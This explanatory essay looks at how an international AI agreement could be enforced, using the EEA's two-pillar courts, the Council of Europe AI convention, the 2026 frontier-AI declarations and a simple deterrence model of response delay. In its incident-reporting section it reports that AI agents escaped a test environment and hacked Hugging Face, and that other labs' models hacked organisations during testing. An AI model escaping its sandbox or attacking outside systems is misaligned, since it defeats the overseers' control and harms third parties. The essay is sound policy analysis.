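# Enforcing an international AI agreement without a supranational court

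## What a two-pillar arrangement is and why the EEA has two courts

An international AI agreement is a treaty in which states promise one another to limit or supervise the development and use of artificial intelligence. A state might promise, for example, to license every training run above an agreed amount of computing power, or to let inspectors test new models before companies release them. Later governments may find such a promise burdensome, so the agreement needs a way to enforce it. The strongest legal option is a court whose rulings override national law, but some states will not accept such a court.

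The European Economic Area (EEA) is a working alternative. It extends the internal market of the European Union (EU) to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are called the EEA EFTA states because they belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). These states apply the same market rules as EU members, but each group has its own surveillance body and court to check compliance. Lawyers call this a two-pillar arrangement. The EEA has worked this way since 1994, but it deals with trade, so parts of its design may not carry over to AI.

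### What happens when a state breaks its promise

Suppose a state has promised to license large training runs, and its parliament then passes a law that exempts one national company.

Under an ordinary treaty, the exemption breaches international law. The country's own constitution determines whether its judges may set the exemption aside, and often they may not. The other parties can protest, negotiate or suspend their own obligations under the treaty. Within limits, they can also take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that international law permits in response to another country's breach. They can take the country to an international court only if it has agreed to that court's jurisdiction.

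If the licensing rule were EU law, the European Commission (the EU's executive) could take the state to the European Court of Justice, whose judgment would bind the state and which could fine the state for ignoring it. At least as important, any national judge who met the exemption in a case would have to refuse to apply it, without waiting for parliament. The court's *Re the Draft Treaty on a European Economic Area (No 1)* (1992), the published report of an opinion from December 1991, explains why EU law has this force. It describes the founding treaty as the constitutional charter of a new legal order, for whose benefit the member states had limited their sovereign rights, and whose subjects include citizens as well as states.

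The EEA copies the first route and largely leaves out the second. The EFTA Surveillance Authority can investigate the exemption and take the state to the EFTA Court, which can declare a breach. The court cannot add a lump sum or penalty payment if the state then does nothing, as Frommelt (2019), in *The two-pillar structure of the EEA*, points out. The exemption itself stays on the books until the state's own institutions deal with it. (Frommelt also writes that the EFTA Court's judgments are not meant to be binding. That is right for the opinions it gives to national courts. It is too broad for its judgments against states, with which the losing state must comply.)

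### Primacy, direct effect and the other terms

Primacy is the principle that a treaty system's law prevails over conflicting national law. Under primacy, a judge would set aside the statute that exempts the national company. Direct effect is the principle that people can rely on a treaty system's rule in a national court even if parliament has not enacted it. Under direct effect, a rival developer could ask a judge to enforce the licensing rule even though no statute contains it.

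Ministers at first wanted the EEA framework to ensure "the direct effect of common legislation" while respecting the full decision-making autonomy of both sides, according to a document in the European history archive CVCE. Those aims are hard to reconcile, and the final agreement mostly preserved autonomy. Protocol 35 leaves it to each EEA EFTA state to give EEA rules priority through its own statute.

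Homogeneity is the aim that the same rule should mean the same thing in both pillars. In the L'Oréal case of 2008, for example, the EFTA Court dropped its own earlier reading of a trade mark directive because the EU's Court of Justice had read it differently (Fredriksen 2015, *The EEA and the case-law of the CJEU*).

The duty of loyalty in Article 3 of the *Agreement on the European Economic Area* requires the parties to take all appropriate measures to fulfil the agreement and to avoid anything that could jeopardise its aims. A state that passed the licensing law but gave the licensing office no staff would probably breach the duty.

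Reciprocity has two meanings. In general, it means that one side's performance depends on the other's, which gives a state a reason to stop performing when others do. For example, one state might stop licensing training runs because another has stopped. In EEA law, it also means that people on both sides should have equally enforceable rights, which gives a state a reason to keep its courts open to foreigners. A Spanish firm in Iceland and an Icelandic firm in Spain should each be able to enforce the same rule before the local courts. The preamble, as printed in the World Intellectual Property Organization's copy of the *Agreement on the European Economic Area* (1994), refers to "equality and reciprocity" and also to individuals' defence of their rights in court.

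### Who does what in the two pillars

Two treaties set up the system. The EEA Agreement, signed in Oporto on 2 May 1992, contains the common rules and binds both sides. The EFTA states then made a treaty among themselves, the Surveillance and Court Agreement, which creates their surveillance body and court.

On the EU side, the Commission monitors compliance and the Court of Justice rules on the law. On the EFTA side, the EFTA Surveillance Authority in Brussels monitors the three states, and the EFTA Court in Luxembourg, which has three judges, hears the cases. The EEA Joint Committee, made up of representatives of the EU and the three states, links the two sides. According to Frommelt, it meets six to eight times a year and decides by consensus, and the three states must first agree among themselves because they have to speak with one voice. The Joint Committee adds new EU rules to the agreement,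 watches for differences between the two courts and handles disputes between the pillars. Ministers meet twice a year in a more senior body, the EEA Council. By 2019 the Council had formally adopted only one decision, on Liechtenstein's entry in 1995, which suggests that the Joint Committee does most of the work.

The two pillars are not completely separate. In competition law, the Commission handles most cases that affect trade between an EEA EFTA state and an EU state. As EU law has grown, the EEA EFTA states have also had to give new powers to their own institutions and, in some cases, to EU ones.

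The table gives the articles of the EEA Agreement that matter most for enforcement.

| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 3 | Sets out the duty of loyalty. |
| 6 | Ties the meaning of rules copied from EU law to the Court of Justice's rulings from before the date of signature. |
| 7 | Makes the EU acts listed in the agreement binding and requires states to put them into national law: a regulation as it stands, a directive in whatever form and by whatever method the state chooses. |
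| 108 | Obliges the EFTA states to create an independent surveillance authority and a court. |
| 109 | Splits monitoring between the Authority and the Commission, which share information and pass on complaints that belong to the other. |
| 110 | Makes payment orders against companies and individuals enforceable through national civil procedure. It does not cover orders against states. |
| 111 | Sends disputes between the EU and an EEA EFTA state to the Joint Committee. |

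Under Article 110, when the Authority fines a company, national authorities may check only that the decision is authentic before enforcing it. Only the EFTA Court can suspend enforcement, though national courts can hear complaints that it is being carried out irregularly. Enforcement in the EEA is therefore considerably stricter for firms than for states. That could be useful for an AI agreement, since many of the actors it would need to restrain are companies.

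Article 111 of the *Agreement on the European Economic Area* gives courts and arbitrators only a small role in disputes between the two pillars. The Joint Committee first tries to settle the dispute. If the dispute is about a rule copied from EU law and is not settled within three months, the parties may ask the Court of Justice what the rule means, but only if both agree. If six months pass with neither a solution nor such a request, the aggrieved side may take a safeguard measure or start the procedure for suspending part of the agreement. Arbitrators may decide whether a safeguard measure goes too far or lasts too long, but they may not interpret the copied rules.

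Some writers call the EFTA Court supranational. This is fair if the word means that a court stands outside any one state, has independent judges, and can rule against a government without its consent. In a stricter sense, the word applies only to courts whose rulings override national law, and the EFTA Court's rulings do not. States worried about keeping control of their own law care about this stricter sense.

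Seven EFTA states negotiated the agreement, but Swiss voters rejected it in December 1992, and Austria, Finland and Sweden left the EFTA pillar to join the EU in 1995. The remaining three seem likely to stay for now. The EU law researcher Yannick Somauroo reports that Icelanders voted by 52.84% to 47.16% on 29 August 2026 against resuming talks on EU membership. Somauroo also describes the two-pillar system as preserving a "fiction" that the three states answer to their own supervisors.

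### The common court that the Court of Justice rejected

The EEA has two courts because the EU's judges objected to a shared one. The EFTA states had agreed to share a court, even though they would have been a minority on it.

Negotiations opened formally in mid-1990. The EFTA states wanted to avoid pooling sovereignty in common institutions, Frommelt writes, but they also hoped for a say in EU decisions. The EU wanted to stop them from picking only the parts of the market they liked. The two sides compromised on a plan for an EEA Court. *Dictamen 1/91* (1991), the Spanish edition of the European Court of Justice opinion that rejected the plan, reproduces the draft articles. The full court would have had eight judges, five from the Court of Justice and three from the EFTA states by rotation. It would have settled disputes between the parties, heard surveillance cases against EFTA states and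 taken appeals in competition cases. National courts in the EFTA states could also have asked the Court of Justice to "express itself" on the meaning of a rule copied from EU law.

The same draft already gave the EFTA states a separate surveillance authority, so only the court remained to be split. Frommelt describes a common authority as part of the original plan. If so, the negotiators had dropped it before the text reached the judges.

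In August 1991 the Commission asked the Court of Justice whether the draft was compatible with the founding treaty of the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor. The Commission believed the system was sound and wanted legal certainty. On 14 December the Court ruled in Opinion 1/91 that the whole system of judicial supervision was incompatible with the treaty.

The European Court of Justice reasoned that identical words in two treaties need not have the same meaning, because a treaty's purpose and context also matter. The EEA agreement concerned free trade and competition, and created rights and duties only between its parties. In the Community, the same rules served a larger project of integration, within a legal order to which states had transferred sovereign rights. Copying the text therefore could not guarantee homogeneity. Article 6 could not guarantee it either, because it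 covered only past rulings and did not ensure that the EFTA states would respect direct effect and primacy.

The Court's main objection was to combining a separate court with rules copied from Community law. It accepted that the Community could join a treaty that had its own court, and even that such a court's decisions could bind the Court of Justice. But as a party to the agreement, the Community would have to follow the EEA Court's reading of an EEA rule, and the aim of homogeneity would then push the Court of Justice to read the matching Community rule the same way. An outside court would thus shape the future meaning of Community law, which in the Court's view conflicted with "the very foundations of the Community".

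These two points left the draft with no good outcome. If the two courts disagreed, the law would no longer be homogeneous across the EEA, and if they agreed because the EEA Court had ruled first, the Court of Justice would have lost control of its own law.

The Court of Justice thought that putting five of its judges on the new court made matters worse, because those judges would struggle to keep an open mind when the same provision came before them again in their other role. *Opinion 1/91* (1993), a case note published by the American Society of International Law, explains the United Kingdom's answer to this. The Court then had 13 judges and needed only seven for a full court, so the eight who were not on the EEA Court could hear a case without anyone who had ruled on it before. The Court did not address this argument.

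The EEA Court's power to interpret the words "Contracting Parties" raised a further problem. In the agreement, the term could mean the Community, its member states or both, depending on who had competence in the matter. The EEA Court would therefore have had to rule on the division of powers between the Community and its member states, which the founding treaty reserved to the Court of Justice.

The European Court of Justice's last major objection was that, under the draft, its answers to national courts in the EFTA states would be purely advisory. It called this unacceptable because it would change the nature of a court whose rulings are binding, and would leave courts in the Community's own member states unsure what legal force such answers had. The objection concerned only what the Court of Justice itself may do. The court did not find that advisory opinions are useless or unlawful in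 general, and the EFTA Court still gives them.

Fredriksen cites commentators of the time who suspected that the Court of Justice was mainly guarding its own rank against a rival. That motive is hard to separate from the principle at stake, which was that the Court of Justice has the final word.

### The version that passed

The negotiators finished a new text on 14 February 1992, two months after the rejection. The Commission's ideal fix was for the EFTA states to accept all future rulings of the Court of Justice, but they found that totally unacceptable, according to the European Court of Justice's *Opinion of the Court of 10 April 1992* (1992), cited as Opinion 1/92. So the parties dropped the common court and planned an EFTA Court instead, with no shared judges and no authority over disputes with the EU. They also removed the clause requiring the Court of Justice to take account of other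 courts' decisions. National courts in the EFTA states could still put questions to the Court of Justice if their governments allowed it, but its answers would now be binding.

Opinion 1/92 approved this version on one condition. The Joint Committee was responsible for keeping the two courts' case law consistent, and the judges of the European Court of Justice worried that a committee of diplomats might do so by disregarding one of their rulings. The parties had already recorded in a minute that the committee's decisions would not affect the Court's case law. The Court required them to make that principle binding, and it is now in Protocol 48. The European Parliament was less satisfied and told the Court that the procedures were so complicated, and the dividing lines so vague, that the parties should revise the text again.

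The judges accepted that the two treaties still differed in aims and context, so they did not treat the homogeneity problem as solved. But the consequences of a disagreement would now fall on the EEA EFTA states. The two courts are formally equal, but in practice the Court of Justice leads. Fredriksen explains that if the courts differ, the Joint Committee can restore a common reading only by letting the Court of Justice prevail. The EEA EFTA states may refuse, but they then risk safeguard measures or the suspension of part of the agreement. The EFTA states' own Surveillance and Court Agreement also requires the EFTA Court to pay "due account" to later rulings of the Court of Justice.

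The Court's main objection arose because the EEA copied rules that already had a supreme interpreter. States that wrote new AI rules together, with no existing court having authority over them, would not face that particular obstacle to a common court. If the EU were a party and the text copied EU law, the obstacle would probably return. In the European Court of Justice's *Opinion of the Court of 18 April 2002* (2002), on a proposed aviation area with non-member states, the Court again asked whether an agreement with copied rules did enough to preserve the autonomy of the Community's legal order.

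## Deciding what enforcement has to achieve in an AI agreement

How much enforcement an agreement needs depends on what the parties have promised. A government that misses the deadline for an incident report can send the report a week later, but one that trains a forbidden model still has the model, whatever it then agrees to. By early December 2026 governments had written one binding AI treaty and a series of non-binding declarations, including two that autumn on the safety of the most advanced models. The United States and China had also settled a few points between themselves, and Britain had proposed a further accord. Neither the treaty nor these newer efforts give anyone the power to penalise a state for breaking its promises.

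### The one treaty

The treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and all three EEA EFTA states, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from states that are. Even if all four came in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

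Signing already has some legal effect. A signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while ratification is pending, as Portfolio.hu explained in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article about the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal.

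The Council of Europe (2024) convention obliges parties to keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will rely on its AI Act. National defence is outside the convention, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run in a military laboratory and most work on a company's unreleased model would therefore fall outside the convention.

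Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention's gaps on companies and national security to limit what it can achieve. Negotiators accepted these gaps so that more countries would join. American negotiators wanted the convention to cover only public uses of AI, partly because Congress had not decided how to regulate companies. The European Commission and many EU governments accepted a looser text because the AI Act would bind EU states anyway.

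Enforcement under the convention is mostly national. Each party must set up an independent body with adequate powers and resources to oversee compliance. It must also report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference, made up of the parties' representatives, can recommend how to interpret the convention and help settle disputes amicably, but it cannot inspect or fine. Two parties in a dispute must negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice, so a court can hear the case only if both agree. The Conference is roughly equivalent to the EEA's Joint Committee, but has no surveillance authority or court alongside it.

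Even this may be too much for some governments. Portfolio.hu suggests that ratification is slow partly because the Conference, although neither a court nor a sanctioning body, could gradually settle what the convention requires and so limit governments' freedom to regulate. The article also attributes the delay to the time parliaments and ministries take. If the first explanation is even partly right, some governments worry about sovereignty even when no court can override their national law.

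### Declarations and talks in autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". (Frontier models are the most capable ones of their time.) The leaders who endorsed it want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026).

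Hindustan Times (2026) counted 22 leaders behind the call at its launch, with none from the United States, China, Britain or France. The call is not binding, and it does not create an agency, define the thresholds or settle what states would do after meeting. But it is the only one of the autumn's texts to propose an international institution with a role in verification.

France followed on 9 November with the Paris Call, a declaration that both governments and companies signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, Japan and Norway, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

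The developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to make sure they can shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a condition open to wide interpretation. Governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

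The declaration leaves oversight with "competent national authorities", and on incidents its signatories only recognised the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its content but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. He seems right about the declaration as it stands, but some of its parts would still be useful to a later enforcement body, because whistleblowers can reveal breaches that nobody outside a company could see and results in a standard format are easier to check.

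The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have dealt with each other separately. After a September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). By mid-November the channel was not yet operating, and the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials (VOA, 2026).

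Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed not to launch any major military operation without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and they haven't yet decided which operations count as major.

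A promise to report incidents through a shared channel may need less enforcement than the other promises. Each side wants to know quickly whether a strange event on its networks is an accident or an attack, and a side that keeps its own accidents quiet can expect the other to do the same. This reciprocity works only while both sides expect to need warnings.

Britain's plan is the newest and the least settled. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Humans should be able to control AI systems and step in when they go wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. Burnham wants the G20 to agree the compact at its Manchester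 summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27–28 November 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

The plan has no enforcement mechanism so far. Its main attraction is its forum, the G20, because the United States and China are both members, but their membership is also its main difficulty. In a September post, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

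### Four kinds of obligation

These texts and more ambitious proposals contain four kinds of promises: to report incidents, to test models before release, to supervise companies and to limit training. They differ in who can break them, how other states would notice a breach and whether anyone can undo its effects.

**Reporting incidents.** A company can hide an incident from its government, or a government can learn of one and not tell the others. Either breach is hard to detect, because the report that was withheld would often have been the main evidence. The Straits Times article *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their models had also hacked other organisations during testing.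 The victims in such cases might have reported the hacks themselves. But an incident that stays inside a laboratory has no outside victim, so other states would depend on whistleblowers or access to the company's records to learn of it.

A late report usually repairs most of the breach, because the other parties then have the information they were owed. Urgent warnings are the exception. If a model has found a way into hospital networks, a report that arrives after the attack does little to help the hospitals.

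Companies required to test models before release can skip a test, hide a bad result or give the testers a weaker version of the model. A state can excuse a favoured company or accept a token test. Releases are public, so a missing test record is easy to spot, but telling a poor test from a good one takes expertise, and some states have far more of it than others. The US counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press.

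Whether anyone can undo the breach depends mainly on how the company released the model. The company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but if it has published the weights (the numbers that training produces and the model runs on), other people have copies and nobody can recall them all. A duty to test before release also does not cover a model that the developer uses only internally.

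**Supervising companies.** A company that breaks a national safety law does not itself breach the treaty. The state breaches the treaty if it never passes the law, or if it passes the law but lets the regulator neglect to enforce it. Other governments can read the statute, but to tell whether the regulator is enforcing it, they need its budgets, staffing figures and a record of inspections and fines over several years.

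The EU's AI Act shows how the national side of such a system can work. Its AI Office oversees the developers of general-purpose models, and firms that break the rules face fines set as a percentage of their worldwide annual turnover, as Business Today reported in *EU's AI Act goes live*. Of the four obligations, this one is the closest to what the EFTA Surveillance Authority already does. Failures are also fairly easy to correct, because a parliament can amend a weak law and a government can hire inspectors, although neither undoes any harm that companies did in the meantime.

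**Limiting training.** The parties might cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, or ban some kinds of training. None of the governments' texts does this, though researchers have drafted a treaty that would, to prevent the development of superintelligence. A company, a government laboratory or an army could break such a limit. Developers can also rent computing power abroad, so a violation may take place outside the developer's own country. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese users renting computing power in overseas data centres, The Straits Times reported. An agreement would have to settle which state is responsible for a training run that a company from one country carries out in another.

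Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for. But once a forbidden run is finished, it cannot be reliably undone. A state can promise to delete the model, but the others cannot easily confirm that no copy survives, and the engineers will remember what they learned. The other parties also could not count on making the model safe. The AI Security Institute wrote in November that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

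### How soon the response has to come

A small model shows how much delay matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature.

Suppose a breach is worth g a month to a state. If the state has exempted a national company from licensing, g might be the extra investment and tax revenue. After T months the other parties respond, perhaps by cutting off access to their chips or markets. The gain then stops, and the state is permanently worse off by b a month than if it had complied all along.

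Governments care more about the near future than the distant future, so each month counts for a fraction d of the month before. With d = 0.99, a benefit a year away counts for about 89% of the same benefit today. The value of the breach is then the sum of the gains in the first T months:

g + g·d + … + g·d^(T−1) = g(1 − d^T)/(1 − d)

The cost is the sum of all the losses from month T onwards:

b·d^T + b·d^(T+1) + … = b·d^T/(1 − d)

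Compliance pays if the gains are no larger than the losses. Both sums contain the same divisor, which cancels out:

g(1 − d^T) ≤ b·d^T

Dividing both sides by b and by (1 − d^T) shows how tempting a breach can be before the threat of a response stops working:

g/b ≤ d^T/(1 − d^T)

If the response to a violation takes six months, compliance is still the better choice when the monthly gain from violating is up to about 16 times the later monthly loss. If the response takes ten years, the gain can be at most 0.43 times the loss. At 14 years, about as long as one EEA dispute with Iceland lasted, the limit is 0.23 times. The monthly gain can equal the monthly loss if the delay is about 69 months, or a little under six years. With a longer delay, the loss has to be larger than the gain.

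If parties take ten years to respond, they need a penalty nearly 38 times as heavy as if they respond in six months. Penalties that heavy are rarely available, particularly against a powerful state, so shortening the procedure may be easier.

These figures rest on assumptions that favor the enforcers. A government that faces an election soon may discount the future more steeply, and with d = 0.97 the limit for a six-month response drops from 16 to about 5. Penalties also tend to weaken over time because the states imposing them want to resume trade. If the penalty lasts only five years (with d again at 0.99), the limit for a six-month response is about 7.

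The model also assumes that the other parties always discover the breach. Suppose instead that they discover it with probability p, and that an undiscovered breach keeps paying g for ever. In the condition, p·d^T then replaces d^T:

g/b ≤ p·d^T/(1 − p·d^T)

With a six-month response and a 90% chance of discovery, the limit falls from 16 to about 5.6. With a 50% chance it falls to about 0.9, and a faster response cannot raise it above 1. So for obligations that are easy to break in secret, such as incident reporting, better inspection may help more than a faster court. T is also measured from the breach, not from the complaint, so it includes any months before anyone notices.

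Mistaken accusations also weaken the incentive to comply, because a state gains less from complying if it may suffer the penalty anyway. If a complying state has a one-in-five chance of facing the same penalty after the same delay, the right-hand side of the original condition shrinks by a fifth, and the six-month limit falls from 16 to about 13. The political effect could be much larger than this modest arithmetic one, since a government that expects false accusations may refuse to sign, or may keep out inspectors whose findings could be used against it. The risk of false accusations limits how far the parties can shorten the procedure, because investigators with less time to check the facts will probably make more mistakes.

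The most serious omission is the case where a response comes too late. In the model, the state still has something to lose when the response arrives, and the other parties can still impose it. If a forbidden training run gives a state a military or economic lead so large that it can ignore the other parties, b is zero. Once the state has that lead, no procedure, however fast, can make compliance the better choice. The same is true if the run produces a system that nobody can control, because a penalty cannot reverse the damage. The condition also counts only what the breach is worth to the state that commits it, although a breach that brings that state very little might still do enormous harm to everyone else.

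For training limits, T has to be shorter than the training run, because inspectors must be able to find the run and have someone stop it before it finishes. A duty to supervise companies can still be enforced through a procedure that takes a year or two, which is closer to what the EEA's institutions were built for.

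## Choosing how parties take on new rules

An AI agreement will need new rules long after its parties sign it. A limit on computing power, for example, weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Suppose, for illustration, that every eight months, better algorithms halve the computing power that a given capability requires. If the parties leave the limit unchanged for m months, it will allow models that would have needed 2^(m/8) times the limit when the parties set it. That is twice the limit after eight months and about nine and a half times after 26.

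The EEA has recently had both short and long delays in taking on EU rules. A routine rule on border control posts applied in the EU from 9 June 2025 but in the EEA EFTA states only from 7 February 2026, according to the Norwegian government's list of Joint Committee decisions, *Beslutninger vedtatt i EØS-komiteen 2025* (2026). The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and about 26 months later the Act was still not part of the EEA Agreement.

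### How an EU rule becomes an EEA rule

The AI Act has gone through enough of the procedure to show where an EEA EFTA state can influence, delay or refuse a rule.

A state has most influence before the EU adopts a rule. When the Commission drafts rules in a field that the agreement covers, it must informally consult experts from the three EEA EFTA states, as it does experts from EU members. Norway sent the Commission a national position on the draft AI Act in 2021, according to a ministry note in *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, an entry in Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. The three states can also comment jointly. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) lists joint comments on five subjects in the six months to May 2026, including a proposed EU Space Act.

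They have no vote, though. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said in September 2026 that talks on adapting EU rules had so far begun only after the EU had finished its work, when there was least room for change. Norway now plans to engage earlier, which Eide called its biggest change in EEA working methods since 1994 (Vísir, *Norðmenn kynna „stærstu breytingarnar frá upphafi“ á EES samstarfinu*, in Icelandic).

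Officials and experts also have to decide whether a rule belongs in the EEA Agreement. The Commission did not mark its draft AI Act as relevant to the EEA, but the EU's member governments did in December 2022, and a Norwegian working group agreed in autumn 2023. Some parts of the Act fall outside the EEA Agreement because it does not cover policing or border control.

The AI Act is a regulation, so the EEA EFTA states must take it as it stands, apart from any adaptations the Joint Committee writes into its decision. These adaptations can be significant. In 2026 the committee incorporated the EU's carbon border mechanism, a charge on the emissions behind imports such as steel and cement. SteelOrbis' *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from January 2027* explains that the decision leaves out Liechtenstein. The decision also counts an importer's purchases across the EU, Norway and Iceland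 together, so nobody can stay under the 50-tonne threshold by splitting them. The EU adopted the mechanism in May 2023. The committee's decision took effect on 18 November 2026, and the rules apply from January 2027, as The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* reported.

Article 102 of the EEA Agreement requires the EEA Joint Committee to decide as close as possible to the EU's adoption of a rule, so that both sides can apply it at the same time. All three EEA EFTA states and the EU must agree. The EU can also cause delay, because the Council, where its member governments sit, may first have to approve a position drafted by the European Commission. In Norway, the foreign minister consults the European committee of the parliament, the Storting, on the acts due at the next Joint Committee meeting, as a June 2026 briefing shows (Stortinget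 2026).

A decision that requires a change in national law does not bind a state until its parliament has consented. Norway's ministry expects to make a reservation for parliamentary consent to the AI Act under Article 103. If six months pass without consent, the states should apply the decision provisionally unless one of them gives notice that it cannot. Twenty-six decisions had passed the six-month mark in April 2026, up from 19 in October 2025.

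Once a decision is in force, a regulation becomes law in Liechtenstein on publication, but Iceland and Norway have to adopt their own legal measures, as the EFTA Surveillance Authority notes in its 2026 scoreboard.

A government that dislikes a rule can usually delay it rather than openly refuse it. The Norwegian government's *EU-rettsakter som etter en foreløpig oversikt vil kunne behandles i EØS-komiteen* (2026), a list of acts for the EEA Joint Committee's March meeting, uses an asterisk to mark acts that are formally ready but that nobody will put forward for now. Article 102 of the EEA Agreement sets a six-month limit for resolving a disagreement, but the period starts only when someone formally refers the matter to the committee, and it never ends before the rule takes effect in the EU. An open refusal can lead to the suspension of part of the agreement, so a government has good reason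 to prefer a quiet delay. Because the three states take a single position, a delay by one usually keeps the rule out of all three.

### The backlog

The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* (2026) defines the backlog as EEA-relevant acts that already apply in the EU but that the Joint Committee has not yet incorporated into the EEA Agreement. It says there will always be a backlog because Norway is not an EU member. The Commission disagrees. Nicolas von Lingen, who heads its EEA unit, told a Brussels seminar in September 2026 that nothing in the agreement provides for a backlog. Von Lingen called timely incorporation a legal obligation and said the delays put the wider internal market at risk (Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard*).

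Euractiv reported a record backlog of 671 acts, compared with 506 in 2014. The official figures from the preceding year were lower and falling, from 615 on 1 October 2025 to 595 on 8 April 2026 and 556 after the committee's June meeting. EU deadlines kept passing over the summer, which may explain part of the rise to 671, but the two sets of figures may also count different things.

The committee has not slowed down, but the number of new EU acts has grown. The committee incorporated 445 acts between 1 January and 24 October 2025, according to the EEA Joint Committee (2025), and its next report implies about 588 for the whole year. In the first four and a half months of 2026 it incorporated 245, compared with 194 in a slightly shorter period a year earlier. EFTA registered a record 807 new EU acts in 2025, up from the usual 300 to 400 a year a decade earlier. If all 807 belong in the agreement,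 the committee would have to incorporate acts more than a third faster than it did in 2025 to keep up.

Much of the backlog is probably due to the volume of acts. Of the 595 outstanding in April, 214 were less than six months late. The oldest cases are political. In May 2026 the committee was still discussing a 2003 regulation on genetically modified food, a 2014 directive on bank deposit guarantees and the EU's 2019 electricity market rules. Euractiv lists some acts that eventually got through, including a 2002 food law that reached Icelandic law in 2025 and the 2008 postal directive, which Norway put into its own law six years late.

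While an EU act waits to be added to the EEA Agreement, the two sides apply different rules. The EU has applied most of a new regulation on waste shipments since 21 May 2026, but shipments to and from Norway still follow the one from 2006. The Norwegian Environment Agency's *New Waste Shipment Regulation delayed in the EEA Agreement* (2026) attributes the delay to circumstances beyond Norway's control. Exporters can follow two sets of waste rules with some extra work. Two different limits on AI training would be a bigger problem, because developers could move their training runs to the side with the looser limit.

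The EU has begun to penalize Norway informally for delays in taking on new rules. Unnamed sources in Brussels told the news agency NTB in May that EU officials now open every meeting with the backlog and turn down Norwegian requests for cooperation in new fields. One of the sources called Norway's conduct cherry-picking, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *EU øker presset på Norge*. By October, according to Energi og Klima's *EUs tydelige beskjed*, the EU was telling Norway that it would have to make concessions on energy if it wanted cooperation on health. This pressure may work, but no treaty specifies the penalties, so a state cannot know in advance what it will lose by delaying.

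### The AI Act's wait

In August 2026 the AI Act was not yet part of the EEA Agreement, and the Storting's information service considered the timing unclear, according to the NTB report *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (Estep, 2026). Norway expected to take on up to 99 further EU acts from the first week of December. The most prominent covered charging stations for lorries and measures against greenwashing, according to *Nye EU-regler kommer til Norge* (Ulvin, 2026). Even if that round included a decision on the AI Act, it could not bind Norway to the Act until the Storting consented.

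One obstacle comes from the two-pillar arrangement. The Act gives the Commission, acting through its AI Office, the exclusive power to supervise developers of general-purpose models. If the EEA EFTA states copied this unchanged, an EU body would have direct authority over companies in countries outside the EU. Norway's ministry therefore concluded in 2024 that the Joint Committee would have to write an adaptation, and talks with the EU were still under way in August 2026. The ministry had also written that Norway would prioritize rapid implementation, so reluctance does not seem to be the main cause of the delay.

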